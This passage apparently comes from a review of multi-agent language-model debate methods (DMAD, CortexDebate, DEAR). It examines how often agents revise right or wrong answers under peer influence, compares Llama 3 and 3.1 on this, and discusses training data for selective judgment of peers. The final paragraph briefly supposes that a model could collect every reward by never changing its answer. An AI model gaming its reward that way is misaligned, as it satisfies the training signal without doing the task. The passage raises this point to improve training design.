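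On TruthfulQA, DMAD reduced beneficial revisions by 43% and harmful ones by only 36%, much like the invented stubborn prompt, yet accuracy rose by 3 points. On MATH-500, CortexDebate reduced harmful revisions by 55% and beneficial ones by only 19%, yet accuracy fell by 7 points. This can happen because the two rates count only minority agents that adopt the majority's answer. A full test should count every revision, including switches to some other answer and revisions in rounds where no answer has the most votes.

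DEAR's rates on the easier questions probably come from few cases. On GSM8K, a vote over the initial answers was right on 93% of 400 questions, so at most about 28 agents can have started with the right answer against a wrong majority. The comparison also lacks a control in which agents reconsider their answers without seeing peer messages. An isolated agent that finds its mistake without reading its peers' messages and arrives at the majority's answer still counts as a beneficial correction.

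It is also hard to tell which part of DEAR improves the results. Its agents receive the strict instruction described earlier, to rederive the key steps before considering any objection, and the second network changes how they write. However, choosing which peers each agent reads does seem to contribute, because accuracy fell both when every agent read all its peers and when no agent read any.

DEAR was right 73.7% of the time over four sets of general and scientific questions, compared with 68.2% for a vote over the initial answers and 65.5% for the standard debate, and it used less than a third of the standard debate's tokens. Some of what the networks learn carries over to other subjects. With GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA, DEAR scored 83.5% using networks trained on science questions and 76.0% using networks trained only on maths, compared with 72.0% for the standard debate.

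### Training the models themselves

Training a language model to judge other agents' answers might work better than prompting it, but the trained model must also reject wrong answers and still accept right ones. Weng and colleagues recommend training on larger and better data, citing the difference between Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1. The table compares these models on both criteria, using the rates for groups without a history.

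| Model | Right answers spoiled by wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by right peers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 61.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.3% | 32.3% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 35.9% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 9.2% | 12.0% |

The newer 70B model changed 37% fewer right answers to wrong ones than the older model did, but it also corrected 67% fewer wrong answers. For the 8B models, the reductions were 42% and 54%. By this measure, the newer models change their answers less often but are not more selective about which ones they change. The two generations also differ in other ways, so better data may not be the cause.

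Training a model to be selective requires examples where peers who disagree with it are right and examples where they are wrong. If they were always wrong, the model could earn every reward by never changing its answer. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by always including one right and one wrong peer, but their models did badly when both peers were wrong. The training set should therefore also contain questions on which every peer is wrong, including some that the model can answer correctly on its own.
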